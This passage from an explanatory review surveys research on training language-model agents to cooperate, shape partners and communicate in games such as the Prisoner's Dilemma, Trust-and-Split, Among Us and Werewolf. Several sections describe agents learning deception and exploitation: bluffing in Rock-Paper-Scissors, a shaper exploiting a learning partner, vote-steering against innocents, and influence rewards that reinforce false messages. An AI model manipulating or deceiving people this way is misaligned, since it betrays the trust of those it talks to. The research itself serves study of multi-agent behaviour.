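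In a repeated game, Bob can respond to a defection in the next round, but his response has to be strong enough to deter Alice. Defecting against a cooperator gains her 2 points. Suppose this makes Bob more likely to defect in the next round by an amount $q$, and Alice then goes back to cooperating. She loses $3q$ points in that round, or $2.7q$ after discounting later rewards by 0.9, as Piche and colleagues do. So Alice gains by defecting unless $q$ is above 0.74, which would require Bob to be quite close to tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. In Trust-and-Split, weaker retaliation would be enough. Claiming everything with the losing hand gains a player only 5 points and a full round of retaliation loses them at least 22.5, so the chance of retaliation would have to rise by only about 23 percentage points. The untrained models evidently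 didn't retaliate that reliably, or the training signal was too noisy for the difference to show.

Ordinary training also teaches only one half of tit-for-tat, which is to defect after the other player defects. Agents learn this easily because it earns them more points immediately. If Alice cooperates after Bob cooperates, she gets fewer points now than she would by defecting. Her cooperation may teach Bob, over the next few updates, that cooperating is rewarded, but she would benefit from this only in later games, and her return counts only rewards from the current one.

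### Why is the combined score not enough?

The simplest fix is to give both agents the sum of their scores. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the sum is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating then raises Alice's reward whatever Bob does, so training teaches her to cooperate unconditionally.

Training agents on the players' combined score works very well as long as both players have had the same training. In Trust-and-Split, agents that Piche and colleagues trained this way earned 49.9 each when playing together, almost the maximum average of 50. Against greedy agents, they earned only 17.5, while the greedy agents earned 50.6.

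The greedy agents scored barely more than they would have as cooperators, but they lowered their partners' scores by 32.4 points. They gained little because the coins a player grabs with the losing hand are worth only 1 each. The cooperators also scored lower than they had to. An agent that claims ten coins with the winning hand and none with the losing hand should average at least 25 against any opponent, since it always gets at least half the coins when they are worth 10 each. The trained cooperators must therefore have given up coins even in some rounds where they held the winning hand. Their training partners had wanted the same outcome, so the cooperators had never had to defend a claim.

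Garcia Segura and colleagues considered a similar change to only one player's reward. If one agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma receives the sum of both payoffs and the other receives only its own, the equilibrium is for the first to cooperate and the second to defect. If only one developer adopted this reward, other agents could therefore exploit that developer's agent.

### How Advantage Alignment works

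Opponent shaping trains an agent to account for how its actions change what the other player learns. LOLA, an early method from 2018, simulates the other player's next learning update and differentiates through it. Agents trained this way can learn tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but the computation required grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes LOLA impractical for language models. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to get a similar effect with much less computation.

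The derivation assumes that Bob learns to maximize his own expected return and that he chooses actions with higher expected returns more often, with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, where $Q$ is an action's expected return. Alice's score depends partly on Bob's actions, so she benefits if the actions that help her also give him high returns. She can't change the immediate rewards of his past actions, but she can affect the rewards that follow them. She should therefore do something good for Bob if he has been good to her, and something bad for him if he has been bad to her.

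In the version that Piche and colleagues adapted for language models, the update for Alice is

$$\sum_t \Big(A_t^{\text{Alice}} + \beta\gamma\, A_t^{\text{Bob}} \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k} A_k^{\text{Alice}}\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t).$$

The first term in the brackets is the ordinary advantage. $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term, and setting it to zero leaves multi-agent GRPO. The inner sum adds up Alice's advantages from earlier rounds, so it is positive if the game has gone better for her than expected. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is slightly below 1, gives older rounds less weight. $A_t^{\text{Bob}}$ measures how much better the current round went for Bob than expected. Bob's update is the same with the names swapped.

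In the first of two rounds of Trust-and-Split, Alice has the winning hand and claims ten coins. Bob either claims none, which gives her 100 points, or claims ten, which gives her 50. If he does each in half of the games with these hands, her advantage is +25 when he claims none and −25 when he claims ten, ignoring the small effect of the second round on her return. In the second round, Bob has the winning hand and claims ten. Alice can claim none, which leaves her with 0 and Bob with 100, or claim ten, which leaves her with 5 and Bob with 50. If she also does each half the time, claiming none gives her an advantage of −2.5 and Bob +25, and claiming ten gives her +2.5 and Bob −25.

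Piche and colleagues divide rewards by 100 in this game and set $\beta$ to 2 and $\gamma$ to 0.96. The size of the extra term is then 2 × 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.115.

| Bob in round 1 | Alice in round 2 | Ordinary advantage | Extra term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed none | Claims none | −0.025 | +0.115 | +0.090 |
| Claimed none | Claims ten | +0.025 | −0.115 | −0.090 |
| Claimed ten | Claims none | −0.025 | −0.115 | −0.140 |
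| Claimed ten | Claims ten | +0.025 | +0.115 | +0.140 |

Trained on the ordinary advantage alone, Alice learns to claim ten coins whatever Bob did. The extra term makes a generous claim more likely if Bob treated her well and less likely if he treated her badly.

Once Alice behaves like this, Bob's ordinary advantage changes too. If he claims ten coins in the first round, he gains 5 points but gets 50 points instead of 100 in the second. Sharing now earns him more points overall, so self-interest alone moves him towards it. Alice can learn to cooperate in the first round in the same way, even though the extra term is zero there because its inner sum is empty.

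The inner sum is positive when Alice has done well, whether because Bob was generous or because she defected while he cooperated. Either way, the update encourages her to be good to him afterwards. This matters less in Trust-and-Split, because grabbing with the losing hand barely changes her score, while Bob's restraint changes it a lot.

The weight of the extra term, $\beta$, must be chosen carefully. In the example, generosity after good treatment is reinforced only if $\beta$ is above about 0.43. Piche and colleagues found that agents tended to become greedy if $\beta$ was too small. If it was too large, agents could increase the extra term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. The researchers chose the smallest value that reliably moved training away from greedy play: 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split.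 These values also depend on the reward scale, because the extra term multiplies two advantages. Dividing rewards by 50 instead of 100 would double the extra term's size relative to the ordinary term.

### What the trained agents do

The following table gives the average scores in Trust-and-Split. The Advantage Alignment agents are 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 models. The cooperators trained on the combined score, and the greedy agents trained on their own scores.

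| First player | Second player | First player's score | Second player's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The scores against greedy agents are close to what tit-for-tat would produce. If Alice cooperates in the first round and then claims everything for nine rounds, she should average 27.25 and a greedy Bob 30.0. She loses a little in the first round and almost nothing afterwards.

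In the last row, the Advantage Alignment agents earned 7.8 points more than the cooperators they played. This suggests some exploitation, but the gap may come entirely from the two of the eight runs that ended in greedy play. If those two runs scored like ordinary greedy agents, they earned 27.5 against themselves and 50.6 against cooperators, who earned 17.5. The other six runs must then have averaged about 46.3 against themselves and 43.0 against cooperators, who earned 43.6. On that assumption, the successful agents didn't exploit cooperators. This rough reconstruction suggests that the method's main weakness is that it sometimes fails altogether, which a developer could deal with by testing each trained agent and discarding the greedy ones.

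One published game shows how the agents retaliate. In round six, Bob claims all ten coins, although he values them less. In round seven, Alice claims all ten with the losing hand. Bob gives way in round eight, and Alice claims nothing in round nine, when she again has the losing hand.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents also learned something close to tit-for-tat. In Split No-Comm, they achieved about 86 per cent of the reward for full cooperation, but it's less clear how forgiving they were. Piche and colleagues first compared the agents' strategy to grim trigger, in which a single defection can end cooperation for good. Their revised paper instead shows a game in which the agent defected for two rounds after a defection and then resumed cooperating. Forgiveness matters because, without it, one misread message or mistaken claim can end cooperation for the rest of the game.

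The extra term is necessary, since the agents became greedy in every run without it. A result from Duque and colleagues may help explain why some runs failed even with it. They prove that Advantage Alignment preserves Nash equilibria, meaning that if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the extra term adds nothing to the expected update. They present this as an advantage, which it is for agents that already cooperate in equilibrium. But claiming everything in every round is also an equilibrium, and the method does not push agents away from it, so it has to establish reciprocity before they settle into greed.

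### Can a new learner exploit the finished agent?

Playing against fixed greedy agents is a fairly weak test of whether an agent can be exploited, because those agents weren't looking for weaknesses in their partner. Piche and colleagues therefore froze their six successful Trust-and-Split agents and trained a new agent against each with multi-agent GRPO. The new agents learned to cooperate. An agent trained with the same algorithm against a frozen commercial model learned to exploit that model.

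This result also supports the explanation of why agents become greedy. The new agents were rewarded only for their own scores and trained with the same algorithm that had produced greedy agents in self-play. The difference was that their partner already retaliated against greedy claims, so those claims no longer improved the agents' scores.

However, a greedy agent may be able to exploit the new agents too. Their partner never grabbed first, so they could have earned just as much by cooperating unconditionally as by playing tit-for-tat, and they may have learned to cooperate unconditionally.

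The test could also have missed weaknesses. Each run took about 12 hours on one processor, a quarter as long as an ordinary Trust-and-Split run, and a longer search might find a way to cheat. Ordinary reinforcement learning also tends to find strategies it can reach through small improvements, so it might miss a more elaborate deception that works only when several unusual messages and claims are combined.

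### Access to the other player's rewards

The training program needs Bob's rewards to compute $A_t^{\text{Bob}}$. These are available in self-play, where one program runs both players, and the finished agent doesn't need them during a game. But two companies training their agents against each other would have to share what each agent is trying to achieve and how well it is doing, which both sides want to hide in a price negotiation.

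Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, propose a way around this. Alice estimates Bob's interests by putting herself in his place. If $Q(s, a, b)$ is the return she expects in situation $s$ when she plays $a$ and the other player plays $b$, her cooperative policy maximizes

$$Q(s, a, b) + \alpha\, Q(s, \hat b, a),$$

where $\hat b$ is her prediction of how Bob will respond to $a$. The second term is her own expected return with the roles reversed.

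In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with $\alpha = 1$ and correct predictions, this gives cooperation a value of 6 and defection a value of 5 if Bob cooperates. If Bob defects, the values are 5 and 2. These values equal the combined scores, so the cooperative policy has the same weakness. Morri and colleagues therefore train a second policy that subtracts Bob's estimated return instead of adding it, and the agent switches between the two policies according to how cooperative Bob has been. A frozen agent trained this way led ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected.

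Morri and colleagues used conventional reinforcement-learning agents rather than language models, in games without messages. Their method also requires both players to have the same actions and the same type of incentives, although the payoffs can differ in size. It therefore fits the Prisoner's Dilemma well but fits negotiation between a buyer and a seller less well, because the buyer's own expected return is a poor guide to what the seller wants.

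The experiments of Piche and colleagues also involve only two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends Advantage Alignment to more than two players by multiplying Alice's past advantages by the current advantages of all the other players. But if Bob has cheated Alice, her past advantages are negative, and the extra term then discourages moves that help Carol as well as moves that help Bob. Morri and colleagues use only two players partly for this reason, since Alice can then tell who defected and punish the right player.

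It's also unclear how well the method works with other language models. The successful agents were all based on Qwen-2.5, and the attempt with Olmo3 failed, with the model producing malformed text.

### Shaping a partner in order to exploit it

Opponent shaping doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation. Garcia Segura and colleagues' method, ShapeLLM, trains one agent, the shaper, to influence an ordinary learner. The two agents play five consecutive games of 20 rounds each. The ordinary learner updates its weights after every game to increase its own score, while the shaper updates only after all five, to maximize its total score. The shaper can therefore learn to accept a loss in an early game if this changes the other agent in a way that raises the shaper's scores in later games.

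The shaper's prompt contains the latest pair of moves and a count of how often each combination has occurred so far. The shaper has to infer from these how the other agent is changing. It doesn't see that agent's weights or rewards, and the two can't exchange messages.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
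| Matching Pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The highest payoff in this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma is 4, for defecting against a cooperator, and the next highest is 3. To average 3.96, the shaper must have defected against a cooperating partner in at least 96 per cent of the rounds.

This is more than the classic extortion strategies or tit-for-tat could achieve, and it depended as much on the partner as on the shaper. An agent that always defects earns at least 1 point per round whatever the other player does, so the partner could have increased its score tenfold by defecting. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the partner kept cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly. Perhaps the partner had almost stopped defecting by then and so had too few examples to learn that defecting would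 raise its score. A learner that kept experimenting might have avoided being exploited.

To check whether the result depended on an unusually trusting partner, Garcia Segura and colleagues repeated the experiment with partners that initially cooperated about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. The shaper averaged at least 3.95 against each of them, and it cut its own cooperation faster against partners that started out more cooperative. They also gave one of two ordinary learners a summary of past moves, but this alone did not produce effective shaping, so the longer training horizon seems to matter.

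The same method can produce cooperation when the shaper's payoffs favour it. In Stag Hunt, two players who both hunt stag get the highest payoff, but a player who hunts stag alone gets less than one who hunts hare. Ordinary learners ended up hunting hare in 90 per cent of runs. With a shaper, both players consistently hunted stag. In another experiment, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma so that it became the shaper's best outcome. The partner kept the ordinary payoffs, so it still had a reason to defect, but it learned to cooperate. Its average payoff was 2.86, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

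Unlike Advantage Alignment, a ShapeLLM shaper needs no access to its partner's rewards, but it has to keep playing the same partner while that partner learns from their games. Most deployed models don't update their weights during a negotiation, so this kind of shaping would matter mainly for agents that their developers keep retraining on recent interactions. These experiments don't show what happens when both players are shapers.

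### Does a varied set of partners make cooperation emerge by itself?

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), mainly from Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, argue that two agents trying to shape each other can end up cooperating without any special algorithm. Their agents are small recurrent networks with a 128-dimensional memory. They play a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which they can only cooperate or defect, and they exchange no messages. These agents are much simpler than the "LLM agent" that VentureBeat said the team trained against a mixed pool of opponents.

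Each agent plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against a random fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nobody tells the agent which kind of partner it faces, so it has to work this out from the moves and adapt during the game.

Weis and colleagues tried A2C, a standard policy-gradient method with a value function, and their own method, Predictive Policy Improvement, in which the agent learns to predict the course of a game and simulates 15 rounds ahead before each move. Both led to cooperation between learning agents. But the agents ended up defecting when they trained only against each other, or when they still met fixed strategies but received information identifying their partner at the start of each game.

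The second failure is more surprising because extra information made the outcome worse. Weis and colleagues explain it with three experiments. They first trained an agent against fixed strategies alone, and it learned to recognize each strategy and find a good response within a single game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which meant cooperating just enough to keep the adaptive agent cooperating while taking more than an equal share. Finally, they trained two extortionate agents against each other. Each pressured the other to cooperate more, first within games and then through weight updates.

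An agent that knows its partner's identity from the start doesn't need to infer it from the partner's moves. Other learners then can't influence the agent by changing how they play, so they gain nothing by cooperating with it.

The last step wasn't always stable. With Predictive Policy Improvement, the two extortionate agents moved to cooperation and stayed there. With A2C, they became more cooperative at first but returned to defection in some of the five runs. The full mixed training still produced cooperation with both algorithms.

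These results can be reconciled with those of Piche and colleagues, whose agents became greedy despite playing against past versions when the Advantage Alignment term was missing. A pool of past versions is much less varied than a pool of random strategies. If an agent and its predecessors all tend towards greed, few of them will reward cooperation, whereas some random strategies will. With the payoffs that Weis and colleagues use, an agent loses 1 point by cooperating and gains 2 if its partner cooperates in the next round. Looking one round ahead, cooperating is therefore worthwhile if it makes the partner at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate next time. A random strategy has a one in eight chance of responding this strongly, whichever move the partner itself has just made. Such strategies are a minority, but they give the agent a reason to find out whom it is playing against.

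Alexander Meulemans, one of the team's researchers, told VentureBeat that developers could get the same effect with standard algorithms such as GRPO by giving their agents partners with different prompts, fine-tuned weights or strategies. This is plausible because language models can already adapt to what they read during a conversation, but the experiments with small networks don't test it. Messages could also interfere with this effect if scripted partners write differently from learning ones. An agent may then recognize which kind it faces from the first sentence, and identifying the partner at the start led the small networks back to defection.

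## Can rewarding the messages themselves teach agents to communicate?

In most experiments so far, agents learned to talk only as a by-product of learning to win. Researchers have also tried rewarding messages directly, usually for changing what other players believe or do. In games about finding a hidden enemy, this seems to work better than rewarding wins alone. But in the clearest experiment, most of the improvement came from teaching agents to understand messages, not from rewarding good ones. Rewarding influence can also reinforce false messages as easily as true ones.

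### Why wins teach so little about talking

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained one player alongside fixed models in each of six hidden-role games. The trained player's role varied from game to game, and it received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise. In Werewolf, which has nearly the same rules as Mafia, the average reward peaked near 0.88 but ended near 0.38. In Avalon it rose from 0.23 to 0.39 but averaged only 0.25 over the whole run. Secret Hitler had the highest final reward, 0.63, though its average over the run was nearly as high, at 0.61. The other three games showed little or no lasting improvement.

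Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Werewolf agent discovered useful ways of accusing and voting but didn't keep them. The peak may also have been luck. Win rates of 0.88 and 0.38 match seven and three wins in eight games, so each point on the curve may average only eight games. If so, an agent with a constant 50 per cent chance of winning would win seven or more of the eight about 3.5 per cent of the time, and would very probably do so at least once in 100 updates.

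A win is weak evidence about any one message because so much else affects the result. Suppose a well-argued accusation raises the villagers' chance of winning from 50 to 54 per cent. Distinguishing this effect from chance would take about 1,250 games with the accusation and 1,250 without it, and no agent sends the same message that often.

Win rates can even miss a skill completely. Mirakhor (2026) tested models from 21 families in more than 8,700 games of Among Us, in which crewmates try to identify a hidden impostor who is killing them. The models also reported their beliefs at fixed points during discussions. Ratings based on wins reflected how well models detected impostors, but not how well they deceived others as impostors.

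Rewarding only the result can work when the result depends mostly on one decision. In Avalon, a good team and an evil team compete over a series of missions, and one good player, Merlin, knows who is evil. If the good team wins the missions, the evil team's Assassin can still win the game by naming Merlin. Zhang and colleagues trained agents for four roles, rewarding them just for winning, and only the Assassin improved clearly. It learned to read the discussion but not to contribute to it. Its responses got much shorter, and it often just agreed with the others during the missions and saved its effort for the final guess.

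One remedy is to divide the credit for a result more finely. In *One Model, All Roles*, Taylor, Yang and colleagues compute separate advantages for turns and for tokens when a model plays every part in a conversation. *Multi-agent KTO* instead trains on individual Werewolf responses labelled desirable or unacceptable, and reports an average win rate of 61 per cent in nine-player games against various models. Labelling requires a rule for deciding which responses are good. Another possibility is to measure how each message affects its listeners.

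### Rewarding a message for what others then believe

Sarkar, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025) built a simplified text version of Among Us for *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Four crewmates and one impostor move between rooms. The crewmates have tasks to finish, and the impostor tries to kill them without being seen. When someone reports a body, each living player speaks twice, using at most 20 tokens each time, and then all vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they finish their tasks or eject the impostor, and lose if only one of them is left. The agents used the 1.5-billion-parameter version of RWKV, a recurrent language model.

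Before the discussion and after each message, the program asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for and records the probability the model gives to each player. The answers don't affect the game, but the program can use them for training because it has a record of who the impostor is.

To train listening, it treats the question as a prediction task with a known answer. If $q$ is a vote for the real impostor and $\tau$ is everything a crewmate has seen and heard, the loss is

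$$-\log \pi(q \mid \tau).$$

The loss is 1.39 if the crewmate assigns the true impostor a probability of 25 per cent, and 0.22 if it assigns 80 per cent. Training on this loss requires no examples of human play.

To train speaking, the program adds up the probabilities that all the living crewmates $C_t$ give to the real impostor and rewards the speaker for the change since the previous question at time $t'$:

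$$B_t=\sum_{k\in C_t}\pi^k(q\mid\tau_t^k), \qquad r_t=B_t-B_{t'}.$$

Suppose Green is the impostor, and the surviving crewmates, Alice, Bob and Carol, assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 to this. Alice says she saw Green leaving the room where the body was. Bob's probability rises to 0.6 and Carol's to 0.4, so the sum goes from 0.9 to 1.5 and Alice's message earns a reward of 0.6. The impostor trains on the same quantity with the opposite sign, so it gains when the crewmates become less sure that Green is the impostor.

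The speaking reward works only if listeners respond to messages. If Bob and Carol ignore Alice, she has no reason to prefer one message to another, as in a babbling equilibrium. The listening loss can fix this because it trains Bob to use whatever information the messages contain, and a language model's first messages already contain some.

### How much did each part contribute?

Sarkar and colleagues tested the parts of their training method against an impostor that had trained only on the listening loss. Untrained RWKV models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters both won less than 20 per cent of games as crewmates. Agents trained by reinforcement learning on wins and completed tasks did clearly better but were still bad at identifying the impostor. Even an agent that started out with this skill soon lost it and voted for every player with equal probability. A vote is only loosely connected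 to the result, since a player can vote correctly and lose, or wrongly and win, depending on how the others vote.

Adding the listening loss raised the win rate a lot, and then adding the speaking reward gave a relatively small further gain. The full method won about twice as often as reinforcement learning alone and more than three times as often as the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. Each method had three runs with different seeds.

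Some or all of the small gain from the speaking reward could be due to better listening, because the runs with that reward also gave the listening loss 30 times as much weight as the runs without it (3.0 against 0.1). Sarkar and colleagues changed the weight because they found that it strongly affected stability.

The listening loss raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's predictions from 20 to 62 per cent. A model with 169 million parameters reached 60 per cent and one with 7 billion reached 65, so the training mattered much more than model size. Agents trained to listen also shared their suspicions without any reward for speaking. This makes sense, because once crewmates respond to messages, a useful message helps to win the game.

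When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out the only player who spoke, the impostor. This convention won almost every game at first, but it fails once the impostor learns to keep quiet or if one crewmate doesn't know it. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by freezing one crewmate. They then trained crewmates and impostors in turn against earlier versions of each other, and the crewmates' win rate settled between 51 and 56 per cent, depending on the seed.

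### Three ways to measure strategic talk

In Among Us, a program can check an agent's beliefs against a hidden fact. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the agent needs to predict the opponent's move, which the conversation can change. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues therefore measure how well an agent understands and influences its opponent. At any point in a conversation, their program can prompt the opponent for its probability of making each move, $p$. It also prompts the agent for a prediction of these probabilities, $\hat p$, and for the probabilities of its own moves, $\pi$.

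Accuracy about the opponent, which *GameTalk* calls internal state evaluation (ISE), is

$$\text{ISE}=-D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat p).$$

It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. Quality of play given the agent's beliefs, or state-relative performance (SRP), is

$$\text{SRP}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\,b\sim\hat p}[u(a,b)]-U_{\min}}{U_{\max}-U_{\min}},$$

where $u(a,b)$ is the agent's payoff and $U_{\min}$ and $U_{\max}$ are the worst and best expected payoffs it could get if its predictions were right. Influence, or leverage opportunity (LO), is the most that any reply could earn against the opponent as it really is:

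$$\text{LO}=\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{b\sim p}[u(a,b)].$$

In this version of Rock-Paper-Scissors, a win scores 2, a draw 1 and a loss 0. Suppose the opponent will play paper with probability 0.6 and rock or scissors with probability 0.2 each. Scissors is the best reply and scores 1.4 on average, so influence is 1.4. But the agent predicts 0.4 for paper, 0.4 for rock and 0.2 for scissors, which gives it an accuracy of −0.105. If it plays scissors, its quality of play is only 0.5, even though scissors is the best reply, because by its own predictions paper would score 1.2, scissors 1.0 and rock 0.8.

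Conchello Vendrell and colleagues prove that the three signals put limits on the agent's expected payoff:

$$\text{SRP}\,(U_{\max}-U_{\min})+U_{\min}-C\sqrt{-\tfrac12\,\text{ISE}}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[u]\;\le\;\text{LO},$$

where $C$ is the range of possible payoffs, 2 in this game. The upper limit holds because no reply can beat the best one. The lower limit starts from what the agent would earn if its predictions were right and subtracts the most that its errors could cost. In the example, the payoff must be between 0.54 and 1.4, and it is 1.4.

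The lower limit is often too loose to be useful. An accuracy of −0.8, typical of the experiments below, makes the subtracted term about 1.26 in a game where payoffs run from 0 to 2. The upper limit can fail because the program's measurements are inexact. In ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, the agent trained with GRPO earned an average of 1.63, above its measured influence of 1.51. The proof assumes exact probabilities, but the program measures them without letting the models reason first, and that reasoning can change the move.

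### Why did better prediction go with worse play?

Conchello Vendrell and colleagues compared the signals as rewards using a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which the trained agent couldn't play paper and its opponent didn't know this. As in their other experiments, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 against a fixed copy of itself, here with GRPO.

| Reward | Wins | Losses | Average payoff | Accuracy | Play given beliefs | Influence |
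|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17% | 49% | 0.61 | −0.77 | 0.54 | 1.18 |
| Game result | 42% | 31% | 1.10 | −0.81 | 0.54 | 1.15 |
| Game result and accuracy | 21% | 43% | 0.76 | −0.71 | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| Game result and influence | 56% | 16% | 1.40 | −0.85 | 0.55 | 1.50 |

The influence reward gave the best results by far. An influence of 1.15 is what one would see if the opponent chose its favorite move 43 per cent of the time and split the rest evenly between the other two. At 1.50, the favorite would have a probability of about 67 per cent. In one published conversation, the agent pretends that it is going to play rock, its opponent sticks with paper, and the agent wins with scissors. (This agent also had a small reward for natural-sounding dialogue, which barely changed the win rate.)

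The win rate alone doesn't show that influence was responsible, because the agent that always played scissors under a weaker KL penalty won 58 per cent of its games without any influence reward. But its measured influence was only 1.12, and it lost 27 per cent of its games, compared with 16 per cent for the agent with the influence reward.

The effect of the accuracy reward, which *GameTalk* calls paradoxical, is less surprising given the results. Prediction improved only slightly, and the agent was hardly better at the game than the untrained model. The reward also credits correct predictions whether or not the agent uses them. The agent earned much less than the one trained only on the game's result, although its opponent was at least as exploitable (1.22 against 1.15).

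The accuracy reward may have interfered with learning to win, because GRPO ranks conversations by their total reward. Suppose the agent wins one conversation, earning 2 for the win and −1.5 for accuracy, and draws another, earning 1 for the draw and −0.2 for accuracy. If the two rewards have equal weight, the totals are 0.5 and 0.8, so training favors the draw.

An agent with enough influence may not need accurate predictions either. If talking about rock usually makes the opponent play paper, the agent can always talk about rock and play scissors without working out what this particular opponent is thinking.

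Conchello Vendrell and colleagues found that rewarding prediction alone didn't help in this game. They had planned to add a reward for acting well on the agent's predictions, but dropped the idea after seeing these poor results, so they didn't test whether rewarding both would work.

### Separate rewards for reading and influencing others

Zhang and colleagues also separate understanding other players from influencing them, but in games with more players and with models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. At certain points, the agent states its beliefs, such as which players it suspects, and the program scores its understanding by comparing those beliefs with the hidden roles. When the agent names a group, the program uses the F1 score, which penalizes both missed members and wrong names. If there are two wolves and the agent names one wolf and one villager, it scores 0.5.

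The agents first trained on reading alone, using transcripts of games. Accuracy improved for nearly every model.

| Model | Team membership in Avalon | Wolves in Werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 to 0.78 | 0.46 to 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 to 0.71 | 0.47 to 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 to 0.70 | 0.33 to 0.44 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 to 0.69 | 0.29 to 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Run not finished | 0.29 to 0.38 |

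The paper is evidently still a draft, since it describes DeepSeek-7B's Avalon curve as a placeholder until a stable run finishes. In earlier runs, this model became better at spotting evil players but worse at recognizing good ones, or the reverse, so the new run rewards plain accuracy. But in a five-player game with two evil players, a model that called everyone good would score 0.60, and most of the models started close to that.

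Better evidence comes from how the scores changed during games. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B's score for identifying wolves fell from 0.42 after the first day of discussion to 0.34 after the third. After training, it rose from 0.53 to 0.75. A fixed guess or better formatting wouldn't easily explain this, so the model had probably learned to use evidence as it accumulated. Four Werewolf runs with different seeds all improved, by 15 to 36 percentage points.

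The influence reward depends on whether other players' later decisions move in the direction the agent intended. One test used One Night Werewolf, which has a single night and a single vote. The agent played the Minion, who knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the Werewolf survives. It chose an innocent player as its target and earned reward if the others voted for that player and not for the Werewolf. The other test used Avalon, where the agent wrote one message before a vote on a proposed team. The other players voted once without seeing the message and again after reading it.

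| Model | Rise in votes for the Minion's target | Rise in team votes that went the intended way |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 28.7% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 21.3% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.2% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.1% | 10.6% |

Each rise is the change from the first 20 training steps to the last 20. Four runs of vote steering with Qwen2.5-7B gave rises ranging from 7 to 26 per cent, so most of the differences between models in that column could easily be due to chance.

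The Avalon test is better evidence of influence because it includes a vote without the message. In the Minion's game, the agent could also raise its score by choosing a target whom the others already suspected, which would be good strategy but wouldn't mean that the message had changed anyone's vote. The Werewolf's team did win more often after training, by 48 per cent with DeepSeek-7B and by 4 to 17 per cent with the other models.

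### Training a whole side

Zhang and colleagues then combined the rewards and trained all the players on one side together. The same weights controlled every player on that side, while each player kept its own role and private information. The reward for a game $\tau$ was

$$R=\lambda_{\text{read}}R_{\text{read}}+\lambda_{\text{inf}}R_{\text{inf}}+\lambda_{\text{aux}}R_{\text{aux}}-\lambda_{\text{fmt}}P_{\text{fmt}}-\lambda_{\text{leak}}P_{\text{leak}}.$$

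The weights $\lambda$ set the importance of each part, none of which rewards winning itself. $R_{\text{aux}}$ rewards useful events such as voting out an enemy, $P_{\text{fmt}}$ penalizes unreadable outputs, and $P_{\text{leak}}$ penalizes revealing secret information in public.

| Game | Win rate at the start | Win rate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Six-player Werewolf | about 0.25 | nearly 1.0 |
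| Nine-player Werewolf | about 0.10 | 0.95 to 1.0 |
| Avalon | near 0 | 0.65 to 0.75 |

This improvement is much larger than the one from outcome-only training, and evaluators who rated complete games also preferred the trained agents. But the reward wasn't the only difference. The outcome-only runs trained one player, who took roles on both sides, whereas these runs trained a whole team for one side. This matters because a single villager who argues well can still lose if the others vote badly. Zhang and colleagues mention that rewarding wins gave an unstable signal in preliminary runs, but they don't show a matching run that trained a whole side on wins alone.

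Leaving wins out of the reward also makes less difference than it might seem, because $R_{\text{aux}}$ is close to a reward for winning. The villagers win Werewolf by voting out the wolves, and $R_{\text{aux}}$ rewards them each time they vote out an enemy.

Some of the early progress may have come from learning the answer format. The reading score in six-player Werewolf started near 0.05, which is worse than random guessing. Guessing would average an F1 of 0.2 if one of the five other players is a wolf and 0.4 if two are, so the untrained model must often have given no usable answer.

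The influence score has a similar complication. The players who follow an agent's suggestion include its own teammates, which share its weights and learn at the same time. Teammates could learn to follow one another by convention, much as Sarkar's crewmates learned to stay silent, and the score would count this as influence.

The wolves' weights never changed, so the wolves couldn't adapt to the villagers' new strategy. Sarkar's crewmates played against impostors that did adapt, and ended up winning only slightly more than half their games. The two games are too different for a direct comparison, but the villagers' win rate of nearly 1.0 would probably be lower against wolves that also learn.

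### When the extra reward changes the goal

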